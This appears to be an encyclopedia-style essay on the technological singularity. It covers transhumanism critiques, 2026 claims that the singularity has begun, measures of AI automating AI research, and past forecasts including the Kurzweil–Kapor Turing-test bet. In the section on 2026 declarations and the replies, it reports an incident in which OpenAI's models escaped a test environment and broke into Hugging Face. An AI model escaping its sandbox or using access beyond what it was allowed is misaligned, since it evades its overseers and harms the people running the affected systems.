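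According to Farman, this led to an "informatic" view of the universe. In this view, all matter, including the brain, consists of information or can at least be captured as information. Humans are therefore one stage in the growth of complexity, and superintelligence will follow them. Because information can move from one medium to another, a mind could move from a brain to a computer.

Farman criticizes the cosmic version of the singularity in Kurzweil's 2005 book, where an intelligence explosion is a step in the awakening of the universe. He calls this awakening a *telos*, an end towards which everything tends. He finds a similar idea in the opening of Huxley's 1957 essay, which describes the universe becoming conscious of itself through a few human beings. Huxley put his hopes in spiritual development rather than computers, so the idea that the universe has such a goal predates the machines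 now expected to reach it.

Philosophers have attacked the informatic view. Katherine Hayles argues that the idea of a mind leaving its body revives the old division between mind and matter, even though the people who hold it call themselves materialists. John Searle's doubt that a simulated brain would have a mind also applies here. If either is right, a computer running a copy of Kurzweil's brain might not be Kurzweil, or might not have a mind at all. David Roden replies to Hayles that computers could still develop powerful minds of some other kind.

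These are serious objections to uploading, and so to much of what Kurzweil hopes for. They hardly affect Good's argument, since a machine with no inner life could still design a better machine. Good's argument assumes only that computers can do design work, and someone can accept that while thinking that talk of an awakening universe is nonsense.

The ethnographies that Farman surveys also show how much transhumanists differ. Anya Bernstein found that Russian transhumanists disagreed about how the mind relates to the body, and thought more about family and the collective than American transhumanists did. Jon Bialecki, who studied Mormon transhumanists, wrote that the two sets of ideas "rhyme", a more cautious claim than Geraci's that one produced the other.

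Farman objects on political grounds to Bostrom's view that it is an existential risk if humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman, even if human life continues. He argues that this view puts the future of computation above the interests of living people. He adds that the movement is overwhelmingly white and mostly Anglo-American, and that it has benefited from close ties to Silicon Valley and the American military. Kurzweil went to work for Google, for instance, and the investor Peter Thiel paid for research on ageing. Syed Mustafa Ali, who draws on critical race theory, has criticised Geraci for neglecting the political side of the subject, especially race and colonialism. Geraci called the criticism powerful and published it in the symposium he introduced with Robinson.

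### TESCREAL and eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who works on the ethics of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres put race at the centre of their account. They coined "TESCREAL" from the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, they argue that these movements provide the main motive for building AGI and that this motive is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics, the attempt to improve human heredity by controlling who has children.

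Gebru and Torres draw their evidence largely from the history of people and ideas. Huxley, who popularised the term "transhumanism", was a eugenicist, and the later movements share members, funders and a high regard for measured intelligence. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited prejudices about race and disability along with the ideas, and that the resulting AI systems harm people who are already disadvantaged.

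Huxley is a real source of transhumanism, but only one of several. The modern movement took its sense of the word "transhumanism" from More, who says he coined it independently. Historians also disagree about other supposed ancestors, such as the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. Farman counts him among Huxley's fellow eugenicists, whereas Hughes writes that he rejected the pseudo-science and authoritarianism of eugenics. Hughes adds that almost all present-day transhumanists firmly support reproductive freedom and consider selective breeding a foolish distraction from gene therapy. Support for reproductive freedom answers the charge of coercion, but parents who are free to choose might still choose according to old prejudices.

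The strength of the eugenics charge also depends on how the singularity is defined. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical essay, defines singularitarianism as the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future. This is close to Vinge's definition and includes neither a merger of humans with machines nor a law of acceleration. The charge applies most directly to the biological route to greater intelligence, where people would select or alter their children, and less directly to a machine that designs machines. The closest link to the machine route is the assumption that all minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, but Chalmers restated Good's argument without relying on such a scale.

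Hughes and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh criticized the acronym in a 2023 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, before the paper appeared. They argued that it groups together philosophies with conflicting principles and overlooks a long tradition of left-wing futurism. The disputes among More, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil over whether a sudden singularity is likely or desirable are good evidence of such conflicts.

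Gebru and Torres can fairly answer that people with a shared origin can still disagree bitterly, as Catholics and Protestants did when they fought wars over a common scripture. Such disagreement doesn't refute their history, but it does make the label less useful for describing people today. Asterisk asks whether "TESCREAL" is informative at all. Someone who knew only that a stranger belonged to the bundle could not tell whether the stranger wanted superintelligence next year or never.

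Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on eugenics. Engineers can test a system built for a stated purpose, but they can't test whether AGI is safe because nobody has specified what it is supposed to do. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems for defined tasks instead. The disagreements over what "everything humans do" means support their point that AGI lacks a specification.

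### What a belief's origin shows about its truth

In 2010 Geraci wrote that the influence of these ideas matters whether or not they are plausible. Around 2018 he went further in *Engineering Prophecies*, saying that the connections with religious prophecy "call into question the likelihood" of transcendent machines and immortal robot bodies, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He conceded that measurable technical progress is better evidence than a vision in the night, but doubted that exponential trends can last.

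The record of failed prophecies is a reason for caution, but how much it proves depends on which predictions it includes. Predictions of the end of the world have all failed, while predictions about what computers will be able to do have a much better record. Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat the best human chess players by 2000, and one did so in 1997. A forecast of self-improving machines resembles both kinds of prediction. Counting failed predictions of human extinction is also a problem, because nobody would be left to record a successful one.

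Wishful thinking is a better reason to discount what a believer says. If people who long for immortality would predict a singularity within their lifetimes whether or not one was coming, their predictions would be no evidence either way. A listener should then set the predictions aside and look at the arguments. The same applies to a sceptic who denies the singularity because the idea frightens her.

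Who benefits from a belief also doesn't settle whether it is true. Religion News Service quotes Adam Becker, the science writer whose chapter on Kurzweil is titled "Machines of Loving Grace", as saying that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve every problem. He has a point, since a warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power. But a company would gain nothing if governments acted on the warning and banned the product. Even when a belief clearly serves someone, that helps explain who pays to spread it. For example, a drug company profits from the belief that its drug works, but the drug may still work.

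These scholars can show how the idea spread, who supported it and what it leads people to neglect, but they could be right about all of that even if a singularity arrived next year. To show that it won't arrive, someone has to find a fault in the argument for it, as Thorstad tried to do with his figures on research productivity.

Knowing a believer's hopes can still help a critic decide where to look for errors. Hope doesn't explain Kurzweil's billionfold ratio well, since a smaller ratio would have given him an earlier date. It could more easily explain his assumption that the growth of computing power would itself keep speeding up, because without that acceleration he would be well over a hundred when the Singularity came. That assumption therefore needs the most careful checking, which critics can do using the price of computation since 2005.

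## The singularity as a gradual process that has already begun

Vinge, Good and Hanson all described a change that people would probably notice, such as a machine that outdoes every human designer or an economy that doubles within a season. Since 2025, several technology leaders have used "singularity" for a period that has already begun, in which people can carry on with ordinary life, including work, without seeing a break.

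### Altman's gentle version

The fullest statement of this idea is *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", but admitted that it felt much less weird than it should. Robots weren't walking the streets, and people still died of disease. He expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, but that the decade would in other respects be unlike any before it.

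Altman described a feedback loop that includes people. Scientists were already saying that AI made them two or three times more productive, and AI researchers could use the same tools to build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and granted that it was not the same as a system updating its own code without help. Fortune (2025) also took him to mean researchers who use AI, not machines that improve themselves. He mentioned two other loops: money earned by AI pays for more data centres, and robots may soon build other robots.

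Altman thinks people hardly notice the change because they adjust so quickly. They are amazed when a program writes a beautiful paragraph, but soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel. He compares progress to an exponential curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve".

A smooth exponential has no starting point, though, so it can't show that a takeoff has begun. The larval loop might supply one, but its criterion is very easy to meet. Engineers were designing chips on computers long before ChatGPT, so if any help from machines in building better machines is enough, the singularity is several decades old. The word "larval" also suggests that the loop will mature unless something stops it, and Thorstad and Forethought disagree about whether it will.

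Altman's event horizon metaphor fits in one respect, since a traveller can cross a black hole's horizon without noticing. But a physicist who knows the black hole's mass can calculate where the horizon is, and nobody has a comparable formula for AI. Crossing a horizon is also irreversible, and Altman gives no reason to think that people could no longer stop the process.

### What each speaker of 2026 meant

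Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, made the first of the year's declarations in January on the social network X. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as writing "we have entered the singularity". *נקודת האל-חזור* (Kikar HaShabbat, 2026) reports that he called 2026 the year of the singularity, so he may have posted twice. He was replying to David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, who had written that AI coding tools let him finish more projects in one holiday than in a decade. Musk's evidence was therefore one programmer's productivity, which does not show that a machine can design its successor.

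Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, were the only ones to name a day. At Stripe's conference in April, they announced that it was "day 119 of the singularity", counting from January 1, according to the transcript of Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*. Friedman, an investor who was then working at Meta, agreed that the singularity had started but called this "the slow part", because people at the AI companies still had to make decisions, hold meetings and sleep. He expected progress to speed up sharply once AI systems took over that work. Altman also believed that the singularity had begun but, unlike Friedman, expected no visible break later on. Gross, also at Meta, said that "we don't really know what a singularity is".

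Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful. *AI Radar #27* quotes him as saying in May that people looking back would realise "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, dates the remark to May 20, just after Google's annual developer conference, while Kahn places it on a Stanford University podcast. Hassabis may have used the phrase more than once. Foothills come before a mountain, so he was not saying that the singularity has arrived. He also left the judgment to people in the future, who will know whether it followed.

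In July, Musk posted "We are in the Singularity". The copy that Shivam reproduces is dated July 22, three days before Altman's podcast interview came out on July 25, although TechCentral (2026) presents the post as agreement with Altman and Srugim's *מאסק ואלטמן* places it a few days after Altman spoke. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk was replying to a post about recent advances in AI, including an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

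On the podcast, Altman said, "We're now, like, in the singularity", but gave no test for this. He added that he and his colleagues used to talk about such a moment at lunch, though not very seriously. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) said he meant a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. That is a reasonable account of Good's idea, but the quoted remarks don't mention such a threshold, and Altman's essay had expressly claimed less.

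The Collisons explained their reasons in a letter to investors on August 19, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. Kahn quotes the letter as announcing that "the world had entered the singularity", which is a claim about the world. The text that the financial technology writer Lex reproduces is more modest and describes a decision about how to run a business. In it, the brothers call the term fuzzy and overworked and write that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning". They distance themselves from "millenarian forecasts" and say they saw a large inflection in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start companies.

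Kahn reports that, by Stripe's figures for 2026, the number of companies incorporating through Atlas, its service for founders, more than doubled. New sign-ups rose by 50% in a year, and the median new customer was earning 50% more than the median new customer of 2025 had at the same stage. According to the letter, innovative firms are more likely to choose Stripe, so its customers are not a fair sample of the economy. Kahn also cites an analysis of US Census data that found smaller changes nationally, with one-person firms increasing by 20% after 2025 while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat.

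Gizmodo's *What if this was how you found out the singularity has begun* criticizes the letter for offering only one meaningful piece of evidence, the rise in new firms. *The silicon god delusion* mocks the letter's "wooly notions stated with axiomatic certainty". The first criticism is fair, but the second is less so because the letter begins by admitting that its main term is fuzzy.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, offered the clearest criterion in a lecture on October 17 at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok, which he published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He described the singularity as a time when AI drastically speeds up science and technology as a whole, so that humans find it hard to keep up. He said in the lecture that "the singularity is here", although in his introduction to the published text he refers to its "early stages".

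Clark quoted Vinge in support, but he puts the pace of progress first, whereas Vinge treated rapid progress as a side effect of the defining event, the creation of a greater-than-human mind. Clark doesn't claim that AI can already build its own successors. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026) reports that he had said in May that this might happen by the end of 2028.

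Clark also thinks people can still influence events. ABC Color's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta de regulación común* (2026) reports that at the same IMF meetings he called on the industry to develop and share "braking" technologies. He had also signed a paper with 21 other AI experts asking governments to prevent an "intelligence explosion". For Clark, then, the singularity has started, but the intelligence explosion can still be avoided. Many of Good's intellectual heirs would find this distinction confusing because they use the two terms for the same thing.

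Musk returned to the subject on November 22. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Musk was replying to a comment about it, and he didn't say which system was superintelligent or what would show that it was.

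Musk announced the singularity in January, July and November. These announcements are consistent with each other if the singularity is a period. But he cited different evidence each time, first a programmer's productive holiday, then a batch of recent advances, and then a proof, and he never said which of these would have been enough.

### The replies

Most of the researchers who disagreed had a stricter threshold in mind. Asked whether the singularity had arrived, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered, "No, and nor does Altman". He pointed out that Altman himself expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. TechCentral says Russell told this to Forbes, whereas Shivam says Business Insider. Business Insider is more likely, because Shivam lists Russell's comments with those of Nick Bostrom and others, and The Week's *Have we reached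 the AI singularity?* also credits Business Insider for Bostrom's.

Russell's reply has little force against Altman's gentle version of the singularity, in which people do most of the research at the beginning, though it would be decisive if Altman had meant Good's threshold. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, objected to the gentle version directly, saying that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity".

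Bostrom compared the situation to falling into a black hole, where everything seems the same after crossing the event horizon as before. He found only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current systems, because they don't go on learning after training. He said using one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". According to Srugim, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney made a similar point about the Hugging Face incident, saying that the model that broke in was exactly the same afterwards and had learned nothing from its success.

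Being unable to learn on the job limits what a single system can do, but Good's machine only has to design a better one, and a model with this limitation could still help to train its replacement. Continual learning would probably speed up this cycle, since each system could build on its own experience, but the cycle could continue without it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, complained in his newsletter that the executives who make these claims have never defined what they mean. That was true of Musk's posts and Altman's podcast but less so of Altman's essay, and Clark offered a definition some weeks later. Marcus also argued that people can still switch the systems off, and that companies which boast of replacing staff with AI often quietly hire people again. He doubts that there will ever be a "single magic moment" that later generations call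 the singularity, and Altman agrees with him on this point.

Yann LeCun, who helped to invent modern neural networks, replied to Musk in November that he had just learned superintelligence existed, "but we still don't have level 5 self-driving", meaning cars that can drive anywhere in any conditions without help. Most 17-year-olds, by comparison, learn to drive in about twenty hours. This is a good objection to the word "superintelligence", which implies superiority in nearly every field, but a weaker one to claims about self-improvement, because a system could be good enough at AI research to build its successor and still be unable to drive.

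Some people agreed with Altman. James Barrat, who has written for years about the dangers of AI, told Business Insider that the Hugging Face breach showed AI had already "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson, a technology analyst interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models in the breach were pursuing a task that people had set, and OpenAI could shut them down. Shivam counts a statement in March by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, that AGI had effectively been achieved as one of the year's declarations, but The Week reports that Huang later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

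### How much AI research AI does

Shivam writes that recursive self-improvement can in principle be checked, because a system is either doing it or not. In TechCentral, two South African experts both accepted it as the test for the singularity. Steven Boykey Sidley, a technology writer, said that Claude would write the next version of Claude with human oversight "only at the edges", and concluded that the singularity had started. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, wasn't confident that it had. They disagree because machines can do anywhere from a little to all of the work, and nobody has said how much is enough.

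| Evidence | Figure | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged into Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote, May 2026 | More than 80% | Anthropic |
| Code per Anthropic researcher, compared with the company's first four years | Almost 10 times as much | Anthropic |
| Speed-up of training code in an internal test | About 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview, 4 times for a skilled human | Anthropic |
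| Progress on one open-ended safety research problem | 97% of the available gain for Claude agents, 23% for two researchers in about a week | Anthropic |
| Daily spending on coding agents by the median OpenAI researcher | From near $0 in February 2026 to about $600 in late August | OpenAI |
| Length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at least half the time | From about 4 minutes in March 2024 to about 12 hours in early 2026 | METR, a nonprofit |

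Only the last row comes from outside the two companies, and it measures ability at set tasks rather than self-improvement. It amounts to a doubling roughly every three months. But human engineers produced much of that progress, so the trend alone can't show how much the machines caused.

The 80% figure is easy to overrate. If writing code takes up 40% of an AI researcher's time and Claude does four-fifths of it instantly, she saves 32% of her time. She then works only about one and a half times as fast, because she still has to choose experiments, wait for them and interpret the results. The true gain could be larger, since this estimate leaves out experiments that nobody would have attempted without Claude, or smaller if checking the code takes a long time.

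In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader estimate, that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Even if the 26% took no human time, people could finish the remaining work only about 1.35 times as fast. The rise over six months is still remarkable, and a few more increases of that size would make the possible speedup much larger.

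OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. A person still had to step in on over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Willison (2026) reproduced a chart from OpenAI's report showing that spending on coding agents began to climb steeply in late July. He guessed that this was when OpenAI's staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a better model led researchers to use far more AI, which is one half of a feedback loop. To complete the loop, the extra use would have to produce a better model sooner than people could otherwise have built it, which spending data can't show.

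People chose the safety problem in the table and wrote the rules for scoring it. Anthropic said that large gaps remain in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue, and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". Its report of Claude's weakness has some credibility because the company has an interest in seeming powerful.

The release dates of Anthropic's leading models offer a rough check that doesn't depend on the company's internal figures. Shivam reports intervals of 444, 186 and 73 days, each about two-fifths as long as the one before, which resembles Yudkowsky's 1996 scenario. If that trend had continued, the next two intervals would have been about 29 and 12 days, but the average for 2026 was roughly 60. Version numbers are partly a marketing decision, so this isn't strong evidence, but it looks more like a company settling into a fast, regular release schedule than a runaway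 process.

None of the published figures shows whether each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires, which is necessary for an accelerating loop. Rosman points out that the companies will hold much of the relevant evidence, so outsiders will depend on what they choose to disclose. The 80% figure, for example, appeared in a post in which Anthropic argued for its preferred safety policies.

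The most recent statements don't claim that the threshold has been crossed either. On the day of Musk's November post, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity controlling an AI that could improve itself recursively without constraint. Ziua News' *Elon Musk ne-a urat pe X* (2026) compares the two posts and notes that Wang was describing a future that Musk considered already here.

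### The older definitions in late 2026

These verdicts apply each author's stated test to the evidence available in late November 2026.

| Definition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ulam: human affairs "as we know them" end | Untestable | Nobody has said how much would have to change |
| Good: explosion of machine intelligence | Unmet | People still choose the goals and supervise the research |
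| Vinge: greater-than-human minds | Unmet for one machine, untestable for a network with its users | AI excels in some fields and fails in others; no test separates a superhuman network from a very useful one |
| Prediction horizon, strong claim | Unmet | Altman correctly expected in 2025 that AI would produce new insights in 2026 |
| Kurzweil (2005): machines worth a billion times all human brains | Unmet | His own projection has a year's machines equalling all human brains only in the early 2030s |
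| Kurzweil (2024): brains connected to AI | Unmet | High-bandwidth links between brains and computers remain a hope |
| Hanson: sudden jump in economic growth | Unmet | The world economy is growing by about 3% a year |
| More (2002): surge into a posthuman condition | Unmet | People still age and die as before |
| Eden (2016): acceleration, discontinuity, superintelligence | Unmet | Nobody has shown general superintelligence, and Altman denies any discontinuity |
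| Altman (2025): AI helps people build better AI | Met | A weak form of this is decades old |
| Stripe: inflection in business trends | Partly met | Sole traders have multiplied, but larger firms have not |
| Clark: science outpaces human understanding | Met in parts of mathematics, not shown elsewhere | Mathematicians need months or years to digest what AI produced at once |

Hanson's test gives the clearest answer. ABC Color reports that the IMF puts world growth in 2026 at 3.1%, a rate that doubles output in about 23 years. The IMF's director thought AI might add up to half a percentage point a year if governments managed it well, which would shorten the doubling time to just under 20 years. The next jump in Hanson's account would cut it to three months or less.

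A recent development in mathematics comes closest to meeting Clark's test. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, on more than 370 unsolved problems. Kahn writes that some mathematicians were grieving and others expected to spend months or even years understanding the proofs. If the results hold up, progress in this one field may have outrun the people who follow it. TechCentral notes that more than 3,300 researchers had signed a declaration warning against results that appear in press releases and blog posts instead of passing peer review.

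Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, since a proof needs no laboratory, patients or waiting. Clark's examples from other sciences are at an earlier stage. He mentions viruses that researchers designed with AI, robots that run laboratory equipment, and drugs that are still in trials.

### Whether "already begun" could be shown false

Altman's version is the hardest to refute. He says that wonders become routine, so people's astonishment at a new system and their indifference to it would both be signs of the singularity, and no experience of daily life could count against him. His forecast that technological progress will keep accelerating is easier to refute, since ten years of slower progress would be evidence against it, but he doesn't say how to measure the rate.

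The Collisons' claim is easier to test, because people can count new firms. If the rate at which people start companies returned to its earlier trend in 2027, the inflection would have been temporary. But a lasting inflection wouldn't prove much. US business applications also jumped during the pandemic in 2020 and stayed high, and hardly anyone considered that a singularity.

Clark's claim can be tested in a more informative way. Like Thorstad, he starts from the falling productivity of research. If AI is now speeding up science as a whole, that trend should reverse. For instance, a billion dollars of drug research should yield more approved drugs. If that number were still falling in 2035, Clark would have been wrong about the singularity as he defines it, even if AI had proved many theorems by then.

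Whether a singularity began in 2026 depends partly on what happens afterwards. Similarly, economists usually identify the start of a recession months later, because one bad month may lead to nothing. If machines take over their own development in a few years, historians will have good reason to look for the singularity's beginnings in the coding tools of 2025 and 2026, but if progress levels off, those tools will count only as a useful invention.

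Hassabis's sentence about looking back allows for this, unlike Musk's posts. Anyone who says now that the singularity has begun is forecasting the rest of the process, and that forecast can be wrong even if every figure from Stripe and Anthropic is correct.

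## What the predicted dates refer to

The dates given by Good, Vinge and Kurzweil refer to different events. Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist by 2000, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence by 2030, and Kurzweil puts the Singularity in 2045. Kurzweil's date for something close to Vinge's event is 2029. Quoted side by side, the three predictions can look like a single forecast that believers keep postponing.

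### The original statements

Good's first date, 1978, was even earlier. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building machines with the latent intelligence of first a small lizard, then a baby, and then "the baby Newton". They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. At that stage he expected "explosive" progress, meaning far faster than in any science before. He gave 1978 as his guess for all this, "for what it is worth". In his 1965 paper, he claimed only that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected one within a few decades.

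Vinge's 1993 essay gives one date for the means to create superhuman intelligence and another for its arrival, and the two are easy to confuse. The abstract says that people would have the "technological means" within thirty years, or by 2023. In the main text, Vinge mentioned a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the last thirty years, so he gave a more specific range, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept this schedule but called the Singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome, so a nuclear war that prevented it would not have counted against his prediction.

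Hans Moravec's dates are the easiest to misread because several refer only to hardware. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that matching the brain would take ten trillion calculations per second and that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed by 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines with enough power and memory in the 2020s. *Robot Predictions Evolution* explains that he raised the requirement to 100 trillion calculations per second, but his date for a $1,000 machine was still about 2030 because the price of computing had been falling faster.

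Moravec dated intelligent robots separately. In a 1995 interview reproduced in Elon University's archive of old predictions, he said that by 2040 "we can have robots that are as smart as we are". Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, quotes a 2009 statement in which he expected robots to surpass people "well before 2050".

Yudkowsky's early date was for a machine he hoped to build himself. Around 2000, the Singularity Institute's website gave a best guess that its AI would pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, depending heavily on funding. Yudkowsky later told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. The disavowal covered both the date and his earlier views on whether such a machine would be safe, which had changed.

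In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Kurzweil's 2005 book gives separate dates for human-level AI and the Singularity. AI Impacts quotes his expectation that computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, "by the end of the 2020s". According to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, he kept both dates, 2029 and 2045, in his 2024 book.

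| Author and year | Date | Event dated | Stated confidence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | 1978 | A machine designs a better one and science advances explosively | A guess | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | By 2000 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not | Missed |
| Moravec, 1998 | 2020s | Cheap hardware as powerful as a brain | No probability | Roughly met, if his estimate of the brain is right |
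| Moravec, 1995 | By 2040 | Robots as intelligent as people | "Can have" | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005–2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any of four routes | Would be surprised otherwise | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | By about 2033 | Superhuman AI | No probability | Open |
| Yudkowsky's institute, around 2000 | 2005–2020 | Its own AI passes the human level | A guess, dependent on funding | Missed and disowned |
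| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2029 | Human-level AI that passes a Turing test | No probability, but he bet on it | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2045 | A year's new machines equal a billion times all human brains | No probability | Open |

Moravec's hardware forecast is "roughly met" because a graphics card that sold for about $1,000 in 2025 performed about 50 trillion standard calculations per second, and several times more in the less precise arithmetic that AI uses. This hardware does not by itself produce a human-level mind.

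In his 1985 paper *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff avoided confusion over what a predicted date refers to by estimating separate dates for six milestones. These ranged from a general theory of problem solving to machines with abilities well beyond those of a single human.

### Why Kurzweil leaves sixteen years

Good expected the step from human-level AI to an intelligence explosion to be short because he thought the hardest work came earlier. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were spent on human beings. He concluded that the main problem was perhaps reaching the intelligence of a lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more than one with a lizard's, but matching a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to that cost. If he was right, anyone who could afford to build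 a machine of average human intelligence could nearly afford to build a genius, which could then work on its successor.

Vinge thought the "Post-Human era" might begin a month or two, or even a day or two, after the event that set off the runaway. Muehlhauser and Salamon quote his answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as humans: "Yes, but only briefly". In a paper on the future of machine intelligence, Bostrom describes a scenario in which an AI reaches radical superintelligence within weeks or hours by repeatedly improving itself, though he also allows for a more gradual transition.

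Kurzweil treats a human-level machine in 2029 as another point on a curve that is already rising. He derives that date from the growth of computing power and the improvement of brain scans, which he expects to supply the software. He dates the Singularity by extending the hardware trend until it reaches his billionfold ratio. If he had used a ratio of one, the Singularity would have come only a few years after the human-level machine.

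His later definition of the singularity gives another reason for the delay, because it requires people to merge with the machines. According to Mediafax, he expects companies to make digital copies of particular people around the end of this decade and brain–computer interfaces to begin influencing decisions in the 2030s. He also expects tiny robots to enter the brain through its capillaries. An AI doing research at computer speed might design these robots quickly, but doctors would still have to find out whether they were safe for people.

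Vinge recognised this difference in the notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005). He defined a "soft takeoff" as a transition that takes years and may have no agreed beginning or end, and listed Kurzweil's book as an example. In Kurzweil's forecast, a singularity in Vinge's sense could therefore happen around 2030, fifteen years before the event Kurzweil calls the singularity. Treating 2030 and 2045 as rival dates compares the start of one process with a late stage of another.

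### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, the first of his two dates. They recorded the bet as *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) with the Long Now Foundation, which hosts long-term wagers. The winner will choose a charity to receive $20,000. Kapor predicted that no computer would pass by then, because he thought a machine without a body or human experience would give itself away in a searching conversation.

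*Passing the Turing test* can mean almost anything until someone settles the details. Turing himself did not fix the length of the conversation or the skill of the judges. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) fills in most of the gaps:

- A committee with one member for each side and a third from the middle ground chooses three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know.
- Each judge chats by text for two hours with each foil and with the computer, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a trial. All four candidates may invent a life story.
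- The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the three foils.

If a computer meets both conditions before the end of 2029, Kurzweil wins. Either man can call for an earlier session if he pays for it.

A session consists of at least three trials, but the published rules don't set how many the computer has to pass. Suppose that a machine is so convincing that each judge ranks the four candidates at random and calls the lowest one the computer. It would pass a single trial 56% of the time, because it would have to match two of the three humans. In a session of three trials, it would pass all three 18% of the time, at least two 59% of the time and at least one 92% of the time. The committee's decision on how many passes are required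 could therefore decide the bet even if nobody disputed what the machine could do.

The bet is still open as of late 2026. In 2014 the organisers of a Turing test announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, although accepting the result would have suited him, and that he expected a long period of dubious claims.

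More recent systems do much better. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a study of nearly 500 people. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI model at the same time, then had to pick the person. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when researchers had told it what sort of character to play, but only 36% of the time without that instruction. The conversations lasted five minutes, or fifteen in a replication. Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, objects that fooling many people for a short time doesn't mean a machine could fool a trained judge for hours. This objection matters here because the bet allows two hours.

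Forecasters mostly favour Kurzweil. In September 2025, users of the online forecasting platform Metaculus gave him an 85% chance on the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). In July 2025, Manifold's prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60%. Manifold will count a win only if the Long Now Foundation announces one, so its traders also had to consider whether anyone would organise the test properly.

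A win for Kurzweil would be weak evidence that a singularity was near. Ben Bergen, a co-author of the San Diego study, said that the models succeeded by making mistakes as a person would. A machine might be excellent at imitating people but unable to design a chip, or the reverse. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a Cambridge centre that studies human-inspired AI, reports that researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago.

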